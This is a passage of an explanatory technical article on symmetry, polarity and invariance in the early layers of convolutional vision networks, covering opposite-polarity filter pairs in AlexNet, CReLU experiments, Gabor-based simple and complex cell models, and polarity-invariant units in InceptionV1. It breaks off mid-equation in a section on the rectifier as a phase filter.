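# Learned symmetries and invariances in the early layers of convolutional vision networks

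## Background: filters, rectification and four kinds of symmetry

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of numbers over the output of the layer below. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the network's answers agree with the labels on its training images. Nobody specifies how the network should treat an edge that is light on the left rather than the right, or vertical rather than slanted. Yet the early layers of trained networks are full of regularities in how they treat such differences. Some grids come in pairs that are near negatives of each other, some units respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and many features recur as rotated copies. These regularities make it easier to work out what happens inside a network because, as Olah, Cammarata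 and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, many copies of one feature need explaining only once.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of learned weights. The layer places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. It repeats this across the image with the same weights at every position, producing a map of responses. Most networks then apply a rectifier, or ReLU, to each response. This is the function max(0, x), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A unit, or channel, is one filter together with its responses after this step.

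*Convolutions for Images*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, applies a filter with two weights, [1, −1], to a white image (value 1) with four black columns (value 0) down the middle. The response is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. When the image is turned on its side, so that the edges run horizontally, every response is 0. The textbook then starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, the standard training method, to adjust them to reproduce the responses to the original image. After ten steps the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93. This exercise trains the filter on the correct responses, whereas a network learning to classify photographs has only the labels, so any edge filters it learns are there because they helped it predict the labels.

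### Why the rectifier makes polarity matter

An edge's polarity describes which side is light and which is dark. The filter [−1, 1] subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. It gives 0, 1, 0 on the dark-to-light row 0, 0, 1, 1. It gives 0, −1, 0 on the light-to-dark row 1, 1, 0, 0, and the ReLU then sets the −1 to 0. The negated filter, [1, −1], gives a positive output only for the light-to-dark edge.

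| Response after the ReLU | Dark-to-light step (0, 0, 1, 1) | Light-to-dark step (1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter [−1, 1] | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Filter [1, −1] | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sum of the two | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

The sum responds to both steps. In general, if r is the response before rectification, then max(0, r) + max(0, −r) = |r|, the size of the response without its sign.

Swapping light and dark replaces every pixel value x by 1 − x, which flips the sign of the response r for a filter whose weights sum to zero. This loses no information, but the ReLU then sets negative responses to zero. A network that uses both positive and negative responses therefore needs two filters, which makes it less surprising that opposite-polarity pairs appear in trained first layers. It also follows that no single rectified filter on raw pixels can ignore polarity, whatever its weights, unless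 it never responds. Ignoring polarity requires at least two filters and a later step that combines their outputs.

### What convolution builds in

Under [−1, 1] the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 0. Shift the row one pixel to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output becomes 0, 0, 1, 0: the same response, one place along. This property is equivariance. Write x for the input, g for a transformation and f for the layer; f is equivariant to g if

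f(gx) = g f(x).

A layer f is equivariant to a transformation g if f(gx) = g f(x), meaning that transforming the image x and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then transforming its output. The g on the left acts on pixels and the g on the right acts on responses, so they need not be the same operation. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) therefore uses different symbols for them. Invariance is the special case in which the g on the right does nothing, so f(gx) = f(x).

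The proof for shifts takes one line. The response at position p to an image shifted by t is the sum over q of x(q − t) w(q − p), where w is the filter. Relabeling the pixels turns this into the sum of x(q) w(q − (p − t)), which is the original response at p − t. The ReLU acts on each position separately, so the equality still holds after it. The equality holds for any weights, trained or random, but fails near the borders of the image. If a layer moves its filters several pixels at a time, the equality is exact only for shifts that are multiples of that step. According to Olah and colleagues, a fully connected network, which has no sliding filters, repeatedly learns the same edge detector at different positions. Convolution generally removes the need for those copies.

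The same algebra is less convenient for rotation. Cohen and Welling show that applying a filter to a rotated image is equivalent to applying the filter, rotated backwards, to the original image and then rotating the resulting map. The result therefore depends on a different filter, which the network may not have. If the network has learned rotated copies of a filter, the stack of their maps is equivariant even though no individual map is. The architecture doesn't require it to learn these copies, and the same is true of mirrored copies for reflection.

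Training data can still supply symmetries that the architecture leaves out. Training recipes for image classifiers commonly flip photographs left to right at random, which gives the network a mirror symmetry with little extra effort. Unless the training set also includes rotated or negative images, families of rotated or polarity-reversed filters have to come from regularities in the photographs themselves or from what later layers need.

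### Four properties that come apart

"Symmetric" can describe a filter, a response, a family of units or a pair of filters. Evidence for one of these kinds of symmetry is often poor evidence for another.

A filter is even if reversing its weights leaves it unchanged, as with [−1, 2, −1], and odd if reversing them gives its negative, as with [−1, 1]. Reversing a two-dimensional filter means reflecting it through the centre, which is the same as a half-turn. Most learned filters are neither even nor odd, but any filter is the sum of an even component and an odd one. One can check all of this from the weights alone.

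Invariance is a property of a unit's response, and even weights do not guarantee that the response is invariant to polarity. The filter [−1, 2, −1], a line detector, has even weights. It gives 2 on a light line (0, 1, 0) and −2 on a dark line (1, 0, 1), which the ReLU sets to zero. Even weights do make the response invariant to reversing the pattern under the filter left to right, because reversing the pattern has the same effect on the sum as reversing the weights. The filter also responds to a step of either polarity, but always at the pixel on the light side, so the location of the response shifts when the polarity is reversed. An experimenter who recorded only the strongest response in the image would therefore call the unit polarity-invariant for steps and polarity-sensitive for lines.

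Equivariance is a property of a set of units taken together. For example, the rectified responses of [−1, 1] and [1, −1] are (1, 0) at a dark-to-light step and (0, 1) at a light-to-dark step. Reversing the polarity of the image swaps the two numbers, so f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right is the swap. Neither unit is invariant, but the pair loses no information, whereas adding the two responses gives an invariant value that discards the polarity. Cohen and Welling regard equivariance as more useful than invariance inside a deep network, because once features are invariant, a later layer cannot determine whether they are in the right spatial arrangement.

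The last kind of symmetry is opposite-polarity pairing, in which the weights of two filters are close to negatives of each other. Such a pair makes an invariant unit possible in the next layer but doesn't guarantee one, because adding the two rectified responses gives |r|, while subtracting them gives r, including its sign. A pair is also easy to mistake for a rotated family. Rotating the odd filter [−1, 1] by 180 degrees gives its negative, so two opposite edge filters can be described equally well as a pair or as two rotated copies. The two descriptions differ for an even line filter such as [−1, 2, −1], which is unchanged by the same rotation but whose negative, [1, −2, 1], is a different filter that responds to dark lines.

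### Gabor filters, simple cells and complex cells

Learned first-layer filters are larger than these toy examples, and many of them look like Gabor filters: patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the border. In the form that Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, give, the weight at pixel (i, j) is

w(i, j) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ),

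where u is the pixel's position measured across the stripes and v its position measured along them. For a filter at angle θ, u equals i cos θ + j sin θ, and the same expression gives v once θ is increased by 90 degrees. The exponential is the fade-out, with σ for its width and γ for how elongated the patch is. The cosine draws stripes of wavelength λ at orientation θ.

The remaining parameter, φ, is the phase, an angle that gives the position of the stripes within the window. At 0 degrees a light stripe runs through the centre and the filter is even, like a smooth version of [−1, 2, −1]. At 90 degrees a light-dark boundary runs through the centre and the filter is odd, like [−1, 1]. Adding 180 degrees to any phase negates every weight, so two Gabor filters that differ only by 180 degrees of phase form an exact opposite-polarity pair. Shifting the stripes by half a wavelength also negates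 the cosine, which is why tolerance to polarity and tolerance to small shifts often occur together.

Much of this vocabulary comes from neuroscience. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen, and classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field, the region of the visual field that can influence its firing, divides into excitatory and inhibitory zones with straight parallel borders, and a map of those zones roughly predicts the cell's response to any shape. Among the simple cells with a narrow centre and matching flanks, 23 had an excitatory centre and 17 an inhibitory one. Tilting the stimulus more than 5 to 10 degrees from a cell's preferred orientation usually reduced the response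 greatly or abolished it.

The other 70 cells were complex. Many of these were just as selective for orientation but responded to a slit almost anywhere in the receptive field. The textbook complex cell is also insensitive to polarity, but the original paper describes one that was sensitive to it. This cell responded to vertical edges anywhere in a region about 16 degrees wide, firing when light came on to the left of the edge and being inhibited when the light was on the right.

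The energy model is the standard account of the textbook version. It takes two Gabor filters at the same orientation and scale, with phases 90 degrees apart, squares their responses and adds the squares. As a striped pattern drifts across the window, one response follows a cosine and the other a sine, and cos² + sin² = 1, so the total stays constant. Squaring removes the polarity, and the second filter responds at the positions where the first gives zero. The toy sum |r| above also removes the polarity, but it still depends on position, dropping to zero as soon as the step moves one pixel.

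A real simple cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so its output resembles that of a ReLU more than that of a squaring function. Lian, Almasi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, object that models with a two-sided function such as squaring assume polarity invariance, when they should explain how cells of opposite polarity come to be pooled. An energy model built from one-sided cells needs four inputs, an opposite-polarity pair at each of the two phases. The paper also notes that the firing of many complex cells in cats varies considerably with phase, so complete invariance is one end of a range. The term "complex Gabor unit" comes from this literature and refers to a network unit that responds to an edge largely regardless of its polarity and exact position, so its invariance need not be complete either.

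### The networks

Much of the evidence comes from three networks. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first layer has filters of 11×11 pixels and moves them four pixels at a time. VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) presented in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, is a family of deeper networks built almost entirely from filters of 3×3 pixels. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a 22-layer network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* and entered in that year's ImageNet recognition contest.

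These are old models, and newer ones classify images far better. Researchers go on using them because they are well mapped. In InceptionV1, people have sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families by what each responds to, so a new measurement has something to be checked against. The five layers, in order from the image upwards, are these:

| Layer | Units | Filters |
|---|---|---|
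| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 pixels, moved two pixels at a time |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 |
| mixed3a | 256 | parallel branches of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters, plus a pooling branch |
| mixed3b | 480 | the same four kinds of branch |

A max-pooling step between conv2d0 and conv2d1 keeps only the largest response in each 3×3 neighbourhood. The 1×1 filters of conv2d1 then take weighted sums across the 64 pooled maps at a single position. conv2d1 can therefore directly add the responses of two filters of opposite polarity, using a positive weight for each.

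## Opposite-polarity filter pairs in AlexNet's first layer

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with 363 weights covering 11×11 pixels in three colours. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016), Shang, Sohn and colleagues paired each filter with the one least similar to it. The two filters tended to look like negatives of each other, with dark stripes in one where the other has light stripes. Shang and colleagues measured how strong this pairing is, proposed that the rectifier causes it, and built networks that don't need such pairs.

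### Measuring how opposite two filters are

The measurement starts by scaling every filter to unit length, so that overall strength plays no part. The inner product of two such filters (multiply matching weights, then add) is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for identical filters, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact negatives. For each filter φᵢ, Shang and colleagues keep the lowest cosine it has with any other filter in the layer,

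μᵢ = min over j of ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩,

and call the filter that gives this value the pairing filter of φᵢ. The relation need not be mutual. Filter A may have B as its pairing filter while B has C, so low values throughout a layer are compatible with loose groups as well as with neat couples.

Shang and colleagues drew a histogram of these values for each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and overlaid one for random filters, with weights drawn from a normal distribution. In conv1, the AlexNet values are centred clearly below zero, while the random ones average only slightly below zero and vary little. The AlexNet histogram moves closer to zero with each successive layer. They conclude that filters in the lower layers tend to have one or a few near-opposites, and that this tendency weakens with depth.

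### What chance alone produces

The random filters serve as a baseline because the lowest of many cosines will be negative even among unrelated filters. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) made precise the folklore that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. For two filters with p random weights each, the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√p, or 0.052 when p is 363. Each AlexNet filter is compared with 95 others, and the lowest of 95 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. Random filters of this size therefore have a μ of about −0.13.

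Small filters give a very different figure. One of the networks that Shang and colleagues trained, a relative of VGG for tiny images, has 64 first-layer filters of 3×3 pixels in three colours, or 27 weights each. The standard deviation is now 0.19 and the expected lowest cosine is about −0.4. A typical μ of −0.4 would be strong evidence of pairing in AlexNet's first layer and no evidence at all in this one. Each layer needs its own baseline:

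| Layer | Filters | Weights per filter | Expected μ for random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv1 | 96 | 363 | −0.13 |
| AlexNet conv2 | 256 | 1,200 | −0.08 |
| AlexNet conv3 | 384 | 2,304 | −0.06 |
| AlexNet conv4 | 384 | 1,728 | −0.07 |
| AlexNet conv5 | 256 | 1,728 | −0.07 |
| Small VGG relative, conv1 | 64 | 27 | −0.4 |

Random filters would thus drift towards zero with depth as well, though only by about 0.06.

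Independent random weights are also a rather weak baseline, because trained filters are smooth and striped and so vary in far fewer ways than 363 independent weights can. If eight Gabor filters share an orientation and a wavelength but have random phases, the cosine similarity between any two is roughly the cosine of their phase difference. It is below about −0.87 whenever that difference is within 30 degrees of 180. Each of the other seven filters has a one-in-six chance of falling in that range, so a given filter has a near-opposite 72% of the time even with no tendency to pair. The histograms show that AlexNet's first layer contains filters of opposite phase, but they don't show whether training pushes phases to exactly 180 degrees apart or just spreads them around the circle.

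The fading with depth is hard to interpret because the deeper layers take rectified responses as input instead of pixels. Reversing the image's polarity swaps the two responses of a first-layer pair, so if a second-layer unit has weights (1, 0) on them, its polarity-reversed counterpart has weights (0, 1). The cosine between these weight vectors is 0, not −1. Deeper layers could therefore contain many polarity-reversed counterparts that this measure doesn't detect.

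### Why a rectifier favours both signs

*The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) uses an image of a disc to show how a ReLU discards one polarity. When a small filter that measures left-to-right change, followed by a ReLU, is applied repeatedly, the disc's interior disappears and only its right-hand edge remains. Keeping the left-hand edge too requires the negated filter, and Shang and colleagues consider such a pair a redundant use of weights.

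*Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a rectifier after a striped filter acts as a filter on phase. The striped filter's response is A cos φ, where A is the strength of the pattern in the image and φ is its phase relative to the filter. After the ReLU, the response is A max(0, cos φ), which is zero for half of all phases. Keeping all the information means recovering both A and φ, which takes two measurements, so every phase must fall in the active half of at least two filters. Without biases, this requires at least four filters for each orientation and scale.

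Four filters are enough only if they form two opposite pairs. Together they must cover every phase exactly twice, so where one filter switches off, another must switch on, and that filter is the negative of the first. Five filters spaced evenly at 72 degrees also cover every phase at least twice, but no two of them are opposites. Opposite pairs therefore keep all the information with the fewest filters, but a network with more than four filters can do without them.

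A network does not always need filter pairs to compensate for the ReLU discarding negative responses. A large positive bias lifts every response above zero, so the ReLU passes them all and preserves the sign information, but it then has no nonlinear effect. Averaging over the image can also make the negated filter unnecessary. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) considers filters that are pure sine waves, as large as the image, followed by a ReLU and an average over all positions. The average is proportional to the amplitude of that wave in the image, and the negated filter would give the same average. Pairs are useful when later layers need information about which features occur where.

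The choice of nonlinearity also matters. *NoT* (2025), a paper on making networks forget data by negating some of their weights, includes a lemma about nonlinearities ψ that satisfy aψ(x) + bψ(−x) = c for some constants with a and b not zero. With such a nonlinearity, one can negate a whole layer and adjust the next so that the output stays the same. A filter and its negative are then interchangeable, so one is enough. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies the condition, since tanh(x) + tanh(−x) = 0, and so does the sigmoid, but the ReLU doesn't. If the rectifier explanation is right, networks with tanh units should benefit much less from forming pairs.

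### Building the pair in: CReLU and absolute value

Shang and colleagues tested their explanation by supplying both signs automatically. Their concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, computes the response r of one filter, makes a negated copy and rectifies both, so that each filter has two outputs:

CReLU(r) = (max(0, r), max(0, −r)).

The paper proves that one can fully recover the part of the input that the filters span by undoing the split in these outputs and applying a pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that aren't square. The paper also tests an alternative, absolute-value rectification, which outputs |r| and so discards the sign.

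Separately learned filters use twice as many weights as either scheme, but they are more flexible because their weights don't have to be exact negatives and each filter can have its own bias. For instance, a learned pair with two negative biases outputs zero for weak responses of either sign. CReLU can't do that, because one of its two outputs is positive whenever r is not zero.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32×32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Shang and colleagues changed the nonlinearity in nearly every layer of an all-convolutional network, and averaged the test error over ten training runs:

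| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | 1.4 | 10.20 | 38.52 |
| ReLU, twice the filters | 5.6 | 9.87 | 36.73 |
| Absolute value | 1.4 | 10.26 | 37.24 |
| CReLU | 2.8 | 9.39 | 33.76 |
| CReLU, half the filters | 0.7 | 9.44 | 36.20 |

The last row is the most informative. Halving the filters under CReLU leaves each layer with as many outputs as in the baseline, and the network does better with half the parameters. It also beats the ReLU network with eight times as many parameters. Some of this improvement may come from CReLU reducing overfitting. In single runs on CIFAR-10, the baseline had a training error of 1.09% and a test error of 9.17%, against 4.73% and 8.37% for the half-size CReLU network.

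These networks differ in seven or more layers, so comparing them reveals little about the first layer specifically. A further experiment on the VGG relative replaced its 64 first-layer ReLU filters with 32 CReLU filters and left the other filters alone. This cut the average error from 6.90% to 6.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.27% to 28.43% on CIFAR-100. Extending the change to the third and fifth layers didn't reduce the error further on CIFAR-10 and reduced it only slightly further on CIFAR-100. The new first layer also had weaker dropout (the random silencing of units during training) and no batch normalisation, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of CReLU. Still, the network did at least as well with half as many first-layer filters when CReLU supplied both signs instead of leaving the network to learn them.

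On ImageNet the baseline was an all-convolutional network similar to AlexNet, with a top-1 error of 41.81%, meaning that its first guess was wrong for that share of the validation images. Shang and colleagues changed progressively more of its layers:

| Layers changed | Top-1 error with CReLU (%) | Top-1 error with absolute value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| conv1–4 | 39.82 | 41.12 |
| conv1–7 | 39.97 | 42.36 |
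| conv1–9 | 40.15 | 43.33 |

CReLU helps most in the first four layers, which fits the observation that pairing is strongest in early layers. However, the conv1–4 network has slightly more parameters than the baseline (10.1 million against 9.4 million). A version with CReLU in every layer and half the filters reached 40.93% with 4.7 million parameters.

Shang and colleagues take the gap between CReLU and absolute value as evidence that good features need both the size and the sign of a response. Their results support a weaker claim for the early layers. Absolute value did slightly better than the ordinary ReLU in conv1–4, tied with it on CIFAR-10 and beat it on CIFAR-100. It did worse when it replaced the ReLU deeper in the ImageNet network. Keeping the sign is better than discarding it, but a network that discards it early loses little compared with a ReLU network of the same size.

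One reason may be that taking absolute values discards less information than it seems to. If two filters have responses r₁ and r₂, and a third filter is the sum of those filters, then |r₁ + r₂| equals |r₁| + |r₂| only when r₁ and r₂ have the same sign or one of them is zero. A layer of overlapping filters can therefore preserve whether two neighbouring edges have matching polarities, even though each output is unsigned. The same issue arises in networks designed to discard phase by taking the modulus of complex-valued filter responses.

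### What the next layer does with the two signs

The opposite pairs vanish in the ImageNet network with CReLU in conv1–4. When Shang and colleagues repeated their histograms for these four layers, the lowest cosines of the trained filters lined up with those of random ones. The network's architecture differs from AlexNet's, but the two first layers match in the number, size and spacing of their filters. The result also addresses part of the worry about the lenient baseline. These filters were trained on the same kind of photographs, so if the regularities of photographs were enough to produce near-opposites, they should have appeared here too. Near-opposites appear only when each sign needs its own filter, which is good evidence for the rectifier explanation.

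CReLU also makes it easy to see how the network uses polarity, because each filter's two outputs have separate weights into the next layer. If these weights were equal, the next layer would respond identically to both polarities, while opposite weights would restore the signed response. In a network with CReLU in conv1–7, the two sets of outgoing weights in conv1 had an average correlation of 0.372, compared with 0.165 for outputs of unrelated filters, so the next layer treats the two polarities of an edge as related but largely distinct inputs. The average correlation between paired outputs' weights ranged from 0.131 to 0.462 in later layers.

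The correlations vary widely around this average, however. Their standard deviation in conv1 is also 0.372, so some filters may have outgoing weights that nearly match. The correlations are probably absolute values, since signed correlations between unrelated weights would average close to zero. If so, a high value could mean either that the next layer discards polarity or that it reconstructs the signed response. InceptionV1 has units that pool the two polarities, but an average like this can't show how common they are.

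Reversing an image's polarity still affects the output of an ordinary network. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) took networks trained on normal images and tested them on negatives of the same images. Accuracy fell significantly, although people usually recognise negatives easily. A network that had discarded polarity in its early layers would have given the same answer for an image and its negative.

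Shang and colleagues also report that CReLU features are more invariant than ReLU features, using a score that Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, had introduced. The score counts a unit as firing when its response exceeds a threshold, which the experimenter sets so that the unit fires for about 1% of random inputs. This share is the global firing rate, G. The experimenter then takes the inputs that excite the unit most, transforms each of them slightly, and finds the share of transformed inputs for which the unit still fires, the local firing rate L. The score is

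S = L / G.

A unit that fires on every input has L = G = 1 and scores 1, while a selective unit that keeps firing under every transformation scores 1/0.01 = 100.

Shang and colleagues tested invariance to mirroring, 15-degree rotations and small shifts, and required the unit to fire at the same position before and after each transformation. The CReLU networks scored consistently higher than the ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. None of these transformations turns an image into its negative, so the scores don't directly measure invariance to polarity.

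Some of CReLU's reported gain could also come from the scoring method, which applied the threshold to the rectified response in ReLU networks but to the absolute value of the response in CReLU networks. Mirroring a vertical edge swaps its light and dark sides, so an odd ReLU filter that fired before stops firing. A CReLU filter still counts as firing because only the sign of its response has changed. One of the tests designed by Goodfellow and colleagues would be more informative. It slides a striped pattern across the unit's window, and a slide of half a wavelength swaps light and dark.

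### Small networks that measure a disc

Photographs contain edges of both polarities, which makes it hard to isolate how much the mixture hurts a network's performance. Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) controlled the mixture in *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, where they trained very small networks to estimate the radius of a disc in the centre of a 32×32-pixel image. The disc was always lighter than its background in one data set, and could be lighter or darker in the other. The brightness of the disc and background varied at random, with a minimum contrast of about a fifth of the full range. The simplest network had one filter, a ReLU and a final layer that took a weighted sum over all positions.

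The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.68 pixels with one polarity and 2.62 pixels with both. With both, the network returned roughly the average radius of the data set for many discs.

Dagès and colleagues explain the failure with a one-dimensional version, a light bar on a dark background. A filter that measures change gives a positive peak at the bar's left edge and a negative one at its right edge, and the height of both depends on the contrast. With a small positive bias b added, flat regions have the value b, and the ReLU cuts the negative peak off at zero, which leaves a dip of depth b whatever the contrast. The final layer can compute the radius from the position of this dip, but it must give zero weight to the left half of the image, where the remaining peak still varies with contrast. The trained weights look much like this design.

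With a dark bar on a light background, the dip is now on the left, where the final layer's weights are zero, and the contrast-dependent peak is on the right, where they are nonzero. Dagès and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, no network with one filter and one ReLU layer can handle both polarities. Adding a second layer solves the one-dimensional problem. It negates the first layer's output, adds b and rectifies again, which leaves a single peak of constant height at one edge of the bar for either polarity. A single layer with a sigmoid instead of a ReLU also works, because the sigmoid is flat at both ends and can fix the height of a peak from above as well as below.

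Increasing the number of filters to 16 reduced the error on discs of both polarities to 1.75 pixels, but this was still above the 0.64 pixels for discs of one polarity. The final-layer weights for the edge filters formed two groups with roughly opposite signs, which the paper tentatively interprets as compensating for the two polarities.

This is probably not a hard limit. Subtracting one ReLU unit from another with the same filter but a different bias gives a response that is flat at both ends, like the simplified sigmoid in the paper's design. A network with several filters could therefore solve the problem, at least in one dimension, so the failure may lie in training. The task is also harder than ordinary edge detection, because the answer must not depend on contrast either. Still, it shows that a second layer makes it much easier to combine the two polarities into one measurement.

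### Networks without a ReLU

Many recent networks use the GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU. It multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so large positive inputs pass almost unchanged and large negative ones become nearly zero. *The Sign Code* (2026) notes that in networks with ReLU, GELU or the similar SiLU, units with positive inputs contribute far more to the result than units with negative ones.

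An opposite pair serves the same purpose with GELU as with ReLU. Subtracting the two outputs gives exactly x, an identity that *Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses. Adding them gives x·erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows that this approaches |x| for large inputs of either sign. The reason for learning pairs should therefore still apply with GELU, provided the nonlinearity comes directly after the filter.

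In ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, each 7×7 filter reads a single channel. The responses are then normalised, and a 1×1 layer mixes the channels before the GELU is applied. Because the 1×1 layer can multiply any response by a negative weight, one filter can supply both signs without a second filter of opposite polarity, much as with CReLU.

The filters fit this expectation. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, 2025) found that the thousands of filters in depthwise-separable networks are mostly rescaled and shifted versions (ax + b) of eight filters. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, 2025) describe the eight as a blob, a sharpening filter, four slightly off-centre edge filters and two centred ones, one for horizontal and one for vertical change. Neither centred edge filter has a negated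 partner among the eight. When Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the learned filters with idealised mathematical versions of the eight, the network classified ImageNet almost as well as before.

This is weaker evidence than a repeat of the AlexNet measurement would be. If the scale factor a can be negative, a filter and its negative count as the same filter, so the search would merge any opposite pairs. The result shows that ConvNeXt doesn't need pairs, but not whether its trained weights contain some. The eight filters also come from the 7×7 layers inside the network, whereas the counterpart of AlexNet's conv1 is the separate 4×4 layer that takes the pixels as input.

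## Edge units in InceptionV1 that ignore polarity

InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. As in AlexNet, the Gabor filters almost always come in pairs that are nearly negatives of each other. The next convolutional layer, conv2d1, contains a family of complex Gabor units, which largely ignore an edge's polarity and exact position. Each of these units has positive weights on several conv2d0 filters of similar orientation, including both members of opposite-polarity pairs.

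### Reading a union from single weights

Because conv2d1's filters are 1×1, a unit has a single weight for each of the 64 channels below it. If m₁ to m₆₄ are the pooled conv2d0 responses at that position, the unit's output is

max(0, a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a₆₄m₆₄ + b).

Anyone who knows what the 64 channels detect can tell from the unit's weights what it adds together. For example, if a filter and its negative have similar positive weights, the unit responds to both polarities. The weights in conv2d2 are harder to interpret because its 3×3 filters have nine weights per connection, and the spatial arrangement of those weights also matters.

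Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call this pattern "unioning over cases", in which the network detects two cases separately and a later unit responds to either. Their main example is deeper in InceptionV1, where separate units detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other for three layers, then both excite units that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues note that the network could have achieved invariance more crudely, by looking for eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

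The edge version takes only two layers and needs no mutual inhibition, because r and −r cannot both be positive at the same position, so at most one member of a pair responds there. Adding the two responses only approximates a union, because max pooling merges neighbouring positions before conv2d1 does the addition. A thin light line has an edge of each polarity, so both members of a pair can respond within one neighbourhood, which makes their sum larger than for a single edge.

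The weights are part of the computation itself, so they are strong evidence that these units combine the two polarities. How completely the units ignore polarity is less certain. The researchers who sorted InceptionV1's units by hand regard the families as ad hoc and gave many units only a few minutes of attention. They also call the filters of conv2d0 messy, meaning that many are imperfect Gabor filters. They suspect that too little training signal reached the early layers, since InceptionV1 predates several methods that make deep networks easier to train. If two filters are only roughly opposite, a unit that weights them equally will still depend somewhat on polarity.

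### Polarity invariance is weaker than phase invariance

A pair's response to a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, shows how much the pair can achieve. Suppose the grating has the same orientation and wavelength as a Gabor filter, and let p be its phase relative to the filter. The filter's response before the ReLU, scaled to peak at 1, is cos p. Without biases or max pooling, the response after the ReLU is max(0, cos p), which is zero for half of all phases.

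The negated filter responds to the other half of the phases, and the two responses sum to |cos p|. Moving the grating by half a wavelength swaps its light and dark stripes but leaves this sum unchanged. The sum still falls to zero at 90 degrees, where a light-dark boundary lies on the centre of an even filter and neither filter responds.

Filling that gap requires filters at other phases. Four filters spaced a quarter of a cycle apart form two opposite pairs, and their combined response is |cos p| + |sin p|. This equals 1 at 0 and 90 degrees and rises to √2 (about 1.41) at 45 degrees.

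| Phase of the grating | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rectified filter | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite-polarity pair | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Four filters, 90° apart | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

For gratings, then, a unit that ignores phase must also ignore polarity, but a unit that ignores polarity can still depend heavily on phase. The remaining variation in the four-filter sum comes from using the ReLU instead of a square. *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard simple-cell model as a Gabor filter followed by rectification and squaring. Four such cells reproduce the energy model exactly, so their sum doesn't vary with phase.

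A pair is the simplest way to ignore polarity, but other combinations work too. Suppose a unit rectifies filter responses r₁, r₂ and so on, then adds them with weights a₁, a₂ and so on. Because max(0, r) − max(0, −r) = r, the totals for an image and its polarity-reversed copy differ by a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …. This difference is zero for every image if the filters, multiplied by their weights, add up to zero. Equal weights meet this condition for an exact pair, and also for three Gabor filters with phases 120 degrees apart, although no two of the three are opposites. The three filters' summed response to the grating stays between 0.87 and 1, so it is flatter than the sum of four.

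Pairs do have an advantage in InceptionV1, because max pooling acts on each filter separately and can upset the cancellation among three filters. With an exact pair and equal biases, reversing the polarity only swaps the two pooled values, so their sum stays the same. Pooling over neighbouring positions also fills part of the gap at 90 degrees, so a real complex Gabor unit may need fewer phases than calculated here.

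### The rectifier as a filter on phase

*Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* covers all of these cases with one piece of mathematics. The ReLU acts only on the phase of a striped pattern and leaves its strength alone, because multiplying by a positive number before or after rectifying gives the same result. Like any repeating function, max(0, cos p) is the sum of a constant and a series of cosines:

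max(0, cos p) = 1/π + ½ cos p + (2/3π) cos 2p − (2/15π) cos 4p + …

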